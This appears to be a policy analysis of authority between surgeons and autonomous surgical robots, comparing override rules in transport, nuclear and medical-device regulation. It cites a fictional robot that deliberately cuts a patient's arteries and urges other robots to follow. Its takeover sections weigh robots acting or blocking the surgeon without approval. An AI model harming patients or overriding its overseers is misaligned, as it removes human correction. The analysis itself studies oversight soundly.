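The same guidance requires that once an operator starts a protective action, it must run to completion. IEEE 603 applies this rule to automatic starts as well and requires a deliberate act to return the system to normal. Otherwise, a measurement hovering around its limit could keep starting and stopping the equipment. The NRC's *Codes and Standards* (1998) made the standard mandatory for new plants and voluntary for existing ones.

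Applied to surgery, the completion rule would seem to let a robot ignore the stop button for the three seconds it needs to seal a bleeding vessel. This is riskier than completing a reactor trip, because an unnecessary trip mainly interrupts power generation, whereas an unnecessary seal or clip can injure the patient. A drafter could limit the rule to movements that are safe even if the robot has misread the anatomy, such as a short withdrawal along the path the instrument has just followed, and exclude clipping and cutting.

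### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 began when the plant lost the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as intended. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. The control-room light for the valve went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought the valve was shut.

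About two minutes into the accident, pumps automatically began injecting emergency cooling water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and feared the system was overfilling. Within minutes they stopped one pump and throttled the flow from another. Coolant kept escaping, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

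The completion requirement did not prevent this. Inserting the control rods has a natural end, but cooling has to continue for as long as the reactor needs it, so someone must eventually decide to reduce it. IEEE 603 also permits designers to provide for deliberate operator intervention.

The NRC sent plants nine bulletins between April and July 1979, according to its *Task II.K*. In an early one, it told operators of reactors of the same make to leave injection running if it had started automatically, until specific conditions were met. One condition was that the coolant was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. Operators could still stop the pumps, but they now needed a measurement to justify it.

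Some surgical actions could have similar conditions. A robot pressing on a bleeding vessel could keep pressing after an ordinary stop command until another clamp is in place or the surgeon confirms a second command to let go. The surgeon needs that second command because the robot may be pressing on the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island, the operators wrongly overrode the automatic system, partly because an indicator was misleading. A bad camera image could mislead a robot as easily as a surgeon.

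The nuclear industry standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, summarised by GlobalSpec (2019), sets criteria for when an operator may start or adjust a safety system and when the plant needs automatic protection or a redesign. A surgical regulator could require a similar analysis. If simulator tests showed that surgeons took two seconds to notice and stop a wrong movement, and the movement could cut a duct in one second, the stop button alone would not be adequate protection.

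In the 1980s, the NRC's *Item B-17* estimated that replacing certain manual controls with automatic ones would cost $53.7 million in equipment and installation across newer and older plants.

### Cars: ten seconds to take over

The most detailed of these rules is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping. The car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver does not have to supervise continuously but must remain available to take over.

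The regulation's introduction promises that the driver can override the system "at any time". The operative text gives the driver less than that:

- **Steering** overrides the system once the driver's input exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which varies with whether the driver appears attentive.
- **Braking** overrides it if the driver brakes harder than the system or holds the car still.
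- **Accelerating** may override it, but must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements.
- The car may reduce or suppress any of these inputs if it detects that the input itself creates an imminent risk of collision.
- During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching the system off until the danger has passed.

A collision counts as "imminent" if the car could not avoid it by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared, which is fairly hard braking. Defining the word this way is much better than leaving it to the manufacturer. A drafter could define an exception for surgery in a similar way, although identifying a duct is harder than measuring distance and speed on a motorway.

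Placing the exceptions so far from the promise risks the kind of confusion that conflicting manuals created for pilots before the Überlingen collision.

When the car reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. The demand must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Within four seconds it must escalate and, unless the car has stopped, include vibration or another warning the driver can feel. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before it begins to stop by itself, though a severe failure can justify beginning at once.

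At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. The regulation can give the driver that long only because the car must keep driving safely. A surgical robot that can no longer identify the ducts should go to its safe state and hand over control from there, rather than keep dissecting for ten seconds while the surgeon assesses the situation.

If nobody takes over, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill in its own lane, or in a better place if it can change lanes safely. The automated system then switches off, and the car may not drive away without manual input. The driver cannot reactivate the system without restarting the engine.

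The regulation also requires the car to confirm that the driver is available to take over, using at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it cannot, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. It must also suspend films and other distractions on its own screens. A surgical robot could similarly check that the surgeon's hands are on the controls before handing over control of an instrument. This would not show that the surgeon understood the situation, since a surgeon can be looking at the operating field and still need time to work out what the robot was doing.

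When a driver switches off lane keeping, other safety systems such as emergency braking and stability control stay on. Similarly, a surgical robot's force limits could stay on after the surgeon takes over.

A broader regulation is close to adoption. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to the draft, numbered 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

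### The person in the driving seat under British law

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not doing so while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. That person generally commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, for example if it runs a red light.

The immunity covers the car's signals and lights but not the driver's condition or qualifications, so it does not excuse a drunk user-in-charge. It also does not protect someone who ignores a transition demand past the time allowed for responding. A person who takes over gets some protection if an offence results from what the car did beforehand, provided they then drive as a careful and competent driver would. This provision would suit a surgeon who takes over with an instrument already in a bad position. The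 Act's immunity concerns criminal offences, and other law governs compensation for injuries.

Each vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally a company, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and for other regulatory duties, according to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. A vehicle that can travel with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

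Authorisation of an automated vehicle covers particular features in particular places and circumstances. It must also specify how each feature is engaged and disengaged, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. A regulator could authorise surgical functions in the same way. Clipping an exposed cystic duct in an uninflamed abdomen would then need separate authorisation from clipping one obscured by scar tissue, and each authorisation would specify how to take over.

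The comparison breaks down over supervision. British law can excuse the user-in-charge because that person does not have to watch the road. A surgeon supervising a robot does have to watch, so a guideline that copied the immunity without changing the duty to supervise would contradict itself. (How to divide fault for surgical harm is a separate question.)

### Ships: a human master who may be ashore

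The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory. IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032.

Under the code, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, whatever the software is doing. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several people may serve as master during one voyage, though only one at a time. Nobody should take command until they have had enough time to understand the ship's situation.

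Under the code, companies should also preserve "the overriding authority of the master". That phrase comes from older shipping rules, which protect a master's safety decisions from pressure by the ship's owner, and it wasn't written to settle conflicts between a master and software. The provision on override is more useful for those conflicts. The control for overriding autonomous navigation should be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and able to give control immediately. Control should be possible from only one place at a time, and people at both ends should be able to see where it is.

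A surgical rule could adopt these provisions with few changes. The word "independent" is particularly valuable because a test engineer can check it by disabling the navigation software and seeing whether the override still works. "Immediately" is weaker because the code sets no time limit. A one-second delay over a satellite link to a large ship may be harmless, but a surgical clip can close in less than that.

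The code is better than most surgical rules on what should happen when the machine cannot continue. The ship should enter a predefined "fallback state", similar to a robot's safe state. The ship's designers may define several fallback states and should assess the risks of each. The conditions for entering and leaving them should be testable. The manufacturer of a surgical robot could supply the same information for each task, so hospitals know in advance whether the robot will hold, clamp or withdraw.

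The MASS Code unrealistically expects crew and remote operators always to be able to take over an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody could promise that when a ship is seconds from a collision, or when a surgeon has to take over with a duct half cut. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls the underlying problem a "capability gap", meaning that a person may have responsibility without the information, time or controls needed to exercise it. He wants the trial period before the binding code to include attempted overrides under time pressure and to study those that fail. The code leaves liability to other law.

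### Defibrillators: a machine that acts without asking

In the presentation, Agler lists automatic insulin pumps and implanted cardiac devices among existing autonomous medical devices, and warns that an autonomous device may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds if it detects a dangerous one. The patient may already be unconscious, so waiting for consent would defeat the device's purpose.

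A clinician can switch off the shocks with an external programmer, and some patients ask for this to be done permanently near the end of life, when repeated shocks would only cause distress. Holding a magnet over most models suspends the shocks temporarily, but patients are not usually given a control for this. The patient therefore chooses whether to have the protection, but while it is on, the device delivers shocks automatically.

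Surgeons already deal with this division of authority. Electrosurgery produces electrical noise that an implanted defibrillator can misread as a dangerous heart rhythm, so the team may turn off the implant's shocks during an operation. Someone then has to monitor the heart with an external defibrillator ready, and the team must restore the implant's settings afterwards. A rule for disabling a surgical robot's protections could similarly require a substitute while a protection is off and a check afterwards that it is back on.

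Defibrillators also deliver shocks by mistake. In 2007 the US company Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires between the implant and the heart, because some were fracturing. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them worldwide. A broken lead can create false signals that set off repeated shocks in a conscious patient who cannot stop them.

More cautious programming can reduce inappropriate treatment. MADIT-RIT, a trial with 1,500 patients published in 2012, compared conventional device settings with two alternatives, one that responded only to faster heart rates and one that waited longer before acting. About 20% of patients with conventional settings received inappropriate treatment, compared with 4% and 5% in the other groups. Deaths also fell by roughly half in the group treated only at faster rates. This is good evidence that a surgical robot allowed to intervene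 without consent should have a high threshold for doing so, tested in patients or realistic models. A drafter could not use the trial to decide where to set that threshold for surgery involving a bile duct.

### Insulin pumps: a machine the patient can switch off

Automated insulin delivery combines a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose every few minutes. The patient or a carer can suspend the pump, return to manual control or disconnect it. They usually have time to do so because blood sugar changes over minutes. Many systems also leave automatic mode if the sensor stops giving reliable readings.

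However, stopping is safe only for a while. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly, draining the insulin pump's battery. If the pump shut down, it stopped delivering insulin, which can lead to dangerously high blood sugar. Tandem had reports of 224 injuries by mid-April. A regulator that treats "off" as the safe state for every device would miss this risk. Surgical robots pose a similar risk. If one stops holding a retractor or maintaining suction, the patient may be safe for a minute, but someone needs to know right away that it has stopped.

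In the table, "start" and "stop" refer to the machine's own action, and "disable" means switching off its ability to take that action again.

| Field and machine action | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Who can disable it | Who is answerable | How fast the decision must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail: automatic braking | The system; the driver can also brake | With TPWS, nobody until the braking period ends | The driver, for a fault and after involving the signaller | The driver for obeying signals; the rail company for equipment and procedures | Seconds |
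| Nuclear: reactor trip and emergency cooling | The system or an operator | A trip runs to completion; operators may reduce cooling when set conditions hold | Authorised plant staff, under written procedures | The company licensed to run the plant | Seconds for a trip; minutes or longer for cooling |
| Cars: automated lane keeping | The driver | The driver, except that the car may suppress or delay an input when a collision is imminent | The driver | In Britain, the authorised company for the driving and the user-in-charge for responding to a transition demand | At least ten seconds for an ordinary handover; less than a second in an emergency |
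| Ships: autonomous navigation | The master, by approving the voyage plan | The master or an operator at a control location | The master or an operator at a control location | The master for safe operation; other law decides liability | Usually minutes, sometimes seconds |
| Implanted defibrillator: shock | The device | A clinician or trained helper with a magnet, if there is time | A clinician, including at the patient's request | The clinician for the settings; the manufacturer for defects | Seconds |
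| Insulin pump: dose adjustment | The algorithm, once the patient turns on automatic mode | The patient or a carer | The patient or a carer | The patient for daily use, the clinician for the prescription and the manufacturer for defects | Minutes |

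## Choosing who prevails by default

A guideline for surgical robots can assign the powers to start, stop and disable an action to different people, as other fields do. It also needs a default rule for disagreements that its specific clauses don't cover.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, treats authority as specific to an action, such as proposing, approving, carrying out or stopping something. Actions that are hard to reverse may need stronger authorisation than routine ones, so a guideline could set different rules for clipping a duct and moving a camera. Drafters can choose from four main rules.

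| Rule | Who can start or resume an action | Who can stop one |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon primacy | The surgeon | The surgeon; the robot may only warn |
| Shared stop | The surgeon | Either |
| Emergency takeover | The surgeon, but the robot may start listed actions in listed emergencies | The surgeon, except perhaps during those actions |
| Earned authority | Whichever has proved better at that step | Whichever has proved better at that step |

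This section leaves out a rule that the robot always prevails because the robot may lack information that the decision depends on. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) respond to the view that doctors should defer to an AI system that is at least as accurate as they are. They argue that accuracy on one question does not make a system an expert on the whole decision, because it may lack what the patient said or what the doctor has learned from years of practice. For example, a robot that identifies ducts well may still have no information about whether this patient would accept open surgery.

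### Surgeon primacy

Surgeon primacy is the easiest rule to state, and it has strong support among people who write about surgery. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), an article in *Frontiers in Science*, predicts that AI will almost certainly outperform surgeons at forecasting what will happen during an operation. It still wants surgeons to remain the primary decision-makers, for three reasons:

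- If people and AI share the work, it will be unclear who is liable for errors.
- AI that learns from past data will struggle with emergencies, unusual cases and procedures nobody has done before.
- Surgeons generally have the best access to the situation and the best understanding of it, and the team's chain of command already depends on them.

It favours an arrangement in which the AI offers several possible next steps, each with a probability of success, and the surgeon selects one, changes it if necessary and carries it out.

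The liability argument is the weakest of these, since a legislature can decide who pays under any of the four rules. The argument about emergencies is stronger, but it depends on the limits of a technology that is improving quickly. The surgeon's understanding of the situation is likely to matter longest, because it includes information no camera can supply, such as what the patient agreed to.

*The Bot is Up!* (Jones and Bramstedt, 2026) bases the same rule on the precautionary principle, or "better safe than sorry". Its HOT-Bot framework (humane, oversight, transparency) requires that the surgeon be able to override or stop the robot at all times and remain accountable for the operation. The paper presents this limit as applying "for now".

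Two fictional cases illustrate the danger. In one, a networked robot deliberately cuts the main blood vessels to a patient's leg and encourages other robots to do the same. An override could help if the surgeon were quick enough. In the other, a robot misses a treatable cancer beside the planned site while no surgeon is supervising. An override would not help, because nobody had noticed the tumour, and a rule about who prevails doesn't guarantee that a surgeon is paying attention.

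*Human-controllable AI* (2025) takes a stricter position. It groups surgical robots with autonomous weapons as high-risk uses in which AI must be only a support tool. It also holds that a design undermines human control if it stops human decisions from taking effect. Read literally, that standard would mean the boundary on Mako's saw undermines human control. This seems too strict, since the boundary enforces a plan the surgeon has approved.

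Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel make the clearest moral case for surgeon primacy in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (2022), although the paper is about diagnostic software. They argue that a machine should not have final authority because it cannot take responsibility for a wrong decision. In their view, the physician has a "prerogative to be wrong" but must have reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion, just as when rejecting a colleague's opinion. A surgical guideline could adopt both principles by letting the surgeon refuse any clip the robot proposes and asking for the reason afterwards.

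Kempt and colleagues also distinguish real disagreements from errors. If the software has misread an image, or the physician has copied the wrong history from the notes, the side that has made no error should prevail. The principle is sound but hard to apply during an operation, because when a robot will not close a clip, the surgeon may be unable to tell whether it has detected the common bile duct or has blood on its lens.

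The main objection to surgeon primacy is that surgeons can be confident and wrong. Surgeons who cut the wrong duct are usually confident that it is the right one. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* itself warns that surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-maker sometimes cause catastrophes by failing to address colleagues' concerns. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, in which five people were seriously injured after a person overruled a computerised safety system. They add that researchers have hardly studied patients harmed when a doctor overrules a correct AI system, so nobody can say how common such harm is.

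### What the surgeon needs to exercise control

A surgeon can have formal final authority but very little actual control. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, does not meaningfully control the weapon. A surgeon who presses "approve" whenever the robot labels a duct is in a similar position.

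In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) work out what meaningful human control requires for different robots. If a robot steers or blocks the surgeon's hand, the surgeon must be able to override it and have enough time and information to judge whether to do so. A boundary that software has learned to draw needs more frequent checking than one the surgeon drew. A robot that stitches intestine needs closer watching than one that mills bone, because soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow. If a robot proposes a strategy, the surgeon must understand the reasons for it and have time to compare it with the alternatives.

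These demands can defeat the purpose of the robot. Automated stitching of tiny blood vessels could let less experienced surgeons offer operations that only a few specialists can do now. But Ficuciello and colleagues note that this benefit is in doubt if only those specialists can supervise the robot properly.

More information on the screen may not solve the problem. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. Approval counts for something only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually refuse. (Whether a surgeon can intervene in time depends on the controls, which are a separate matter.)

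### Shared stop

Under shared stop, the robot may halt itself or refuse a command, but only the surgeon can start or resume an action. ROBODOC and nuclear reactors already had automatic stops like this. The argument for using it in surgery is that, during most of an operation, a needless pause wastes a few minutes, while a wrong cut can injure the patient for life.

The difficulty is deciding what the surgeon must do before resuming. If pressing a button is enough, a mistaken surgeon may press it and carry on. If the surgeon must first obtain new evidence, the robot has a veto until that evidence arrives, and the delay could kill a bleeding patient. A reasonable compromise is to require new evidence only before a step that is hard to reverse, such as a clip or cut, and to drop the requirement when the patient is bleeding.

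One possible form of evidence is a second doctor's opinion, which Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed for diagnosis, calling it the "rule of disagreement". Pozzi and colleagues object that this takes time and may only add a third opinion. For a disputed duct in a stable patient, a dye X-ray would usually be more useful than another doctor looking at the same screen.

### The disputed duct in numbers

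A worked example shows why the robot's accuracy alone does not settle who should prevail. All the figures are invented. Suppose the surgeon identifies the tube correctly 98% of the time and the robot 99%. Their errors are independent, and each is as likely to mistake the cystic duct for the common bile duct as the reverse. Before anyone looks, the tube is equally likely to be either. In 10,000 such judgements:

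- both are right 9,702 times;
- only the robot is right 198 times (10,000 × 0.99 × 0.02);
- only the surgeon is right 98 times (10,000 × 0.98 × 0.01);
- both are wrong twice.

They disagree 296 times, and the robot is right in 198 of those cases, or about 67%.

Suppose the robot recommends cutting and the surgeon wants to wait. A wrong cut causes 100 units of harm and a needless pause causes 1. Following the robot carries a 33% chance of a wrong cut, so the expected harm is 33. Pausing carries a 67% chance of being needless, so the expected harm is 0.67. Following the robot is therefore about 50 times more harmful on average, even though the robot is twice as likely to be right.

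The same holds if the surgeon wants to cut and the robot objects. The average loss is 67 from cutting and 0.33 from pausing, so an objection from either of them is a good reason to pause.

The general rule is short. Let *p* be the probability that acting is right, *A* the cost of acting wrongly and *W* the cost of waiting wrongly. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *A* on average and waiting costs *p* × *W*, so acting is better only when

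*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *W*).

For the disputed duct, the threshold is 100 ÷ 101, or about 99%. If a surgeon who is right 98% of the time objects, the robot can reach that threshold only if it makes no more than one error in about 4,900 judgements.

Suppose instead that an artery is bleeding and the robot recommends clipping a vessel at once, but the surgeon thinks it is the wrong vessel and wants to wait. Acting wrongly and waiting wrongly now each do 100 units of harm, so acting is better whenever it is more likely than not to be right. With the same accuracy as before, acting on the robot's advice does 33 units of harm on average and waiting does 67.

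The next table adds up the cost of all 296 disagreements under three ways of settling them.

| Who prevails | Disputed duct | Bleed |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon | 9,999 | 19,800 |
| The robot | 4,949 | 9,800 |
| Whoever wants to wait | 148 | 14,800 |

For the duct, stopping whenever either the surgeon or the robot objects is by far the best policy. For the bleed, it is better than following the surgeon but worse than following the robot.

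The figure of 148 depends on the pause leading to the right decision. If surgeons who wrongly want to cut resume half the time, the figure rises to about 5,100, slightly worse than obeying the robot. Most of the benefit of shared stop therefore comes from the check that follows the stop.

### How the assumptions change the result

The example depends on assumptions that often won't hold in real operations. The next table shows the average cost when the robot would act and the surgeon would wait, with one assumption changed at a time.

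| Change to the invented figures | Robot right when they disagree | Duct: cut or pause | Bleed: act or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33 or 0.67 | 33 or 67 |
| The surgeon also makes half of the robot's errors | 75% | 25 or 0.75 | 25 or 75 |
| Unusual anatomy: surgeon right 95%, robot 90% | 32% | 68 or 0.32 | 68 or 32 |
| Robot reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time | 16% | 84 or 0.16 | 84 or 16 |
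| Acting is right nine times in ten before anyone looks | 95% | 5 or 0.95 | 5 or 95 |

Pausing is better for the duct in every row. The result for the bleed is much less certain because it reverses in two rows. A drafter can therefore be fairly confident about stopping before an irreversible step in a stable patient, but should be much more cautious about letting a robot act alone in an emergency.

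Shared errors misleadingly make the robot look better. The robot is now right in 75% of disagreements, but it and the surgeon are both wrong 50 times in 10,000 instead of twice. In those 50 cases they agree, so no rule about disagreement applies. Such errors are likely if the robot learned from recordings of surgeons and uses the same camera as the surgeon.

Unusual anatomy matters more than its frequency suggests because it leads to more disagreements. Based on the figures in the table, the robot and the surgeon disagree in 14% of unusual cases and 3% of ordinary ones. If one patient in ten has unusual anatomy, that group accounts for about a third of all disagreements, and the robot is right in only 55% of disagreements. It would still be right for 98% of all patients, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise an accuracy figure that is a poor guide to how often the robot is right when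 the surgeon disagrees.

A robot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so when it reports 99% confidence, it is right 99% of the time. The poorly calibrated robot in the table is right only 90% of the time when it reports that confidence. A hospital that trusted the display would expect an average loss of 33 per disagreement from following the robot in a bleed, but the actual average would be 84.

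### Emergency takeover

The bleed example suggests that a machine should sometimes act without waiting for permission. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make that case for cars, using probabilities. In their first situation, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. A warning prevents the accident only if three things happen:

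P(prevented by warning) = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not acting) × P(driver responds to the warning)

Automatic braking removes the last term, so it always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a surgical robot detects 95% of arterial bleeds and 99% of the cases in which the surgeon has not reacted, and that the surgeon responds in time to 80% of its warnings. Warnings would then deal with about 75% of the bleeds the surgeon had missed, and automatic action would deal with about 94%, provided the action itself worked.

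This advantage comes with more harmful false alarms. Inagaki and Sheridan show that the computer intervenes wrongly at the same rate under both designs, but a false warning is mostly annoying, while needless braking can get the car hit from behind. A needless clip could do even more harm. The problem is worse when emergencies are rare. If one check in 1,000 finds a real bleed and the robot raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, it will intervene wrongly about ten times for every correct intervention.

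In the second situation, the driver starts to change lanes as a faster car approaches from behind. "Hard protection" briefly ignores the driver's steering, much like an Airbus limit, while "soft protection" only stiffens the wheel, like a Boeing one. Hard protection prevents more accidents when the computer is right, but blocks a safe lane change when the computer is wrong.

In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and other colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They recommend letting the person take back authority. Surgeons may react differently from drivers, but the finding is a reason to start any list of emergencies with rescues,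 such as pressing on a bleeding vessel, and to leave out blocks on the surgeon's movements.

Ficuciello and colleagues consider a stronger version for surgery, which they call "restricted unconditional autonomy". The robot would choose and carry out a narrow task, and the surgeon could neither approve nor prevent it. Their example is a severe bleed from an aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery), where a robot working inside the vessel might stabilise the patient faster than a person could. No robot had this power when they wrote, but they suggest that comparisons of robots with surgeons might one day justify it. They also describe a milder version in which the robot's plan starts by default and the surgeon has a short time to veto it.

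A serious weakness of this rule is that the robot must first recognise the emergency. Emergencies are rare, so there are few cases to train or test it on, and *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* expects AI to struggle with them. Each entry on the list should therefore have a measurable trigger, a single permitted action and a time limit. The surgeon should be able to cancel the action unless tests show that stopping halfway does more harm than finishing.

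Patients should also know about the list. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that informed consent may need to cover the surgeon's power to override a robot, and their argument is especially strong if nobody can stop the robot for a few seconds.

### Earned authority

Emergency takeover makes an exception for a few crises, whereas earned authority would use evidence to decide who prevails at every step. The robot might have authority over the spacing of stitches, for example, while the surgeon decided which tube to cut. The idea fits wider research on people and machines. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, relates meaningful human control to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability.

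Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. Ability includes enough time, information and tools as well as skill. Making a surgeon answer for a cut that the robot completes before anyone can react violates this principle, because the surgeon's responsibility exceeds their power to affect the result. Letting a robot choose clips in inflamed tissue when it has been tested only on healthy organs also violates it, because nobody has shown that the robot's ability matches its authority.

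*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* describes an arrangement in which surgeons choose which steps to delegate based on their experience, the difficulty of the case and the patient. A regulator could use test results to set limits and let surgeons choose within them.

However, ability can change during an operation. Blood on the lens makes the robot less capable, and fatigue may do the same to the surgeon. If authority shifted with every change, the robot could hand back control of a clamp while the surgeon still believed the robot had it, leaving nobody in control. A safer version of the rule would assign authority for each step before the operation. During the operation, the only change allowed would be for the robot to lose authority, after a clear announcement.

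The rule could also reinforce itself. Surgeons who stop performing a step may lose skill at it, and a later comparison would favour the robot even if the robot had not improved. Hospitals would need to keep surgeons in practice and compare the robot with surgeons who still did the step regularly.

There is also a moral objection. Kempt and colleagues base the physician's final authority on responsibility, and would not remove it merely because a machine had more knowledge. Earned authority should therefore cover only questions of fact and skill, not what the patient would want.

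### Matching the rules to the five disagreements

No single rule works for all five disagreements in the gallbladder example. The following combination fits the arguments and the present evidence best.

| Disagreement | Default | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| The two read the anatomy differently before anyone acts | Shared stop: no clip or cut until someone has new evidence, and then the surgeon decides | In a bleed, the surgeon may decide at once |
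| The robot proposes a step and the surgeon rejects it | Surgeon primacy | Emergency takeover, if the robot has proved better in a listed emergency |
| The robot is acting and the surgeon wants it to stop | Surgeon primacy | Emergency takeover, for a listed action that is more dangerous half finished |
| The robot stops and the surgeon wants it to go on | Shared stop: the surgeon may resume after dealing with the cause | The surgeon may take over the instruments by hand at once |
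| The surgeon commands a movement and the robot blocks it | Shared stop: a second, deliberate command releases the block, after new evidence if the step is hard to reverse | Earned authority, for a proven limit on something measurable, such as force; in a bleed, the second command alone is enough |

Under these defaults, the surgeon has final authority over nearly everything, but sometimes only after a delay. The robot can impose a delay where waiting would do little harm, but it cannot start any action. The list of emergencies should stay empty until a manufacturer has evidence for an entry.

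The exceptions for bleeding favour the surgeon even though the invented figures favoured the robot. Those figures assumed the robot was right 99% of the time and well calibrated. In bench tests without bleeding, SRT-H chose the next step correctly 97% of the time. Until someone measures a robot's accuracy during real bleeds, a regulator that sided with the robot would be relying on a result that a modest drop in accuracy could reverse.

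### What evidence would justify changing the rule

The most useful number is how often the robot is right when the surgeon disagrees with it. Overall accuracy can hide this, as the example of unusual anatomy shows. Manufacturers could measure that rate through shadow deployment, but it would be slow. If the robot and surgeon disagree in 3% of operations, collecting 100 disagreements takes about 3,300 operations, and the estimate would still be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

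Moving from surgeon primacy to a shared stop needs the least evidence, because the robot's objections only have to be right often enough to justify a pause. With the invented figures, that means right more than about 1% of the time. In practice the threshold should be higher, since surgeons will learn to resume without looking if the robot stops too often. Inagaki and Sheridan warn that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and that no single threshold suits every user. A trial should therefore count needless stops as well as the errors the robot catches.

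**From shared stop to emergency takeover.** For each emergency on the list, the manufacturer should show that the robot does better than practising surgeons in the same kind of case, including patients with unusual anatomy. It should also show how often the robot wrongly detects an emergency and how much harm the resulting action does.

Moving from a shared stop to giving the robot earned authority over an irreversible step would require far more evidence. In the worked example, cutting against the surgeon's objection made sense only if the robot made no more than one error in about 4,900 judgements. To be 95% confident of that error rate, a tester would need to see about 14,700 independent judgements in a row without an error. SRT-H's success on eight gallbladders falls far short of that.

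A regulator should also test whether surgeons exercise the authority they already have. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns decisions inside AI companies, suggests measuring how many deliberately flawed proposals human reviewers override. A hospital could do this safely in a simulator by having the robot mislabel some ducts. If surgeons approved most of the wrong labels, giving them final authority would protect patients much less than it appeared to, and the hospital would need to improve the checks before giving the robot more tasks.

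Any authority the robot gains should also be reversible. A software update, a new camera or a different group of patients can make old test results irrelevant, and the robot should then return to the more cautious rule until new tests support giving it wider authority. It should also return to that rule if reviews of real disagreements show it doing worse than it did in the trial.

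## Making the surgeon's override work

The default rules give the surgeon the final say in almost every disagreement. But the surgeon can use that authority only if they notice that something is wrong and the controls take effect before the robot has finished.

In the FDA slides from August 2026, Agler listed six risks that autonomy may introduce:

- The device may carry out an error before the user can interrupt or override it.
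- The patient may come to harm, for example through uncontrolled bleeding.
- Users may distrust the device and reject its advice or actions, losing the benefit.
- The device may not adapt to unusual anatomy or an unexpected change in the patient.
- Automation bias may lead clinicians to defer to the device even when it is wrong.
- Users who have less to do may lose track of the patient or the device and be less able to step in.

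The slides suggest general remedies, such as user testing and studies on the bench, in animals and in patients, but they don't specify how fast an override must work. They also leave the drafter with a conflict. A warning that makes surgeons more sceptical of a robot when it is wrong may also make them ignore it when it is correct.

### How far a tool travels before it stops

The distance an instrument covers after it starts to go wrong is simple to estimate:

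distance = speed × (noticing time + reacting time + halting time)

Noticing time runs from the start of the wrong movement until the surgeon realises it is wrong. Reacting time runs from then until the surgeon works the control, and halting time from then until the tool is still. Suppose these take 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, which are invented figures. The total is 1.2 seconds, so a tool moving at 5 mm per second travels 6 mm. If the nearest structure that must not be touched is 2 mm away, the tool can safely move at no more than 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 mm per second. (The formula slightly overstates the distance, because a tool that slows down evenly covers only half as much ground while halting.)

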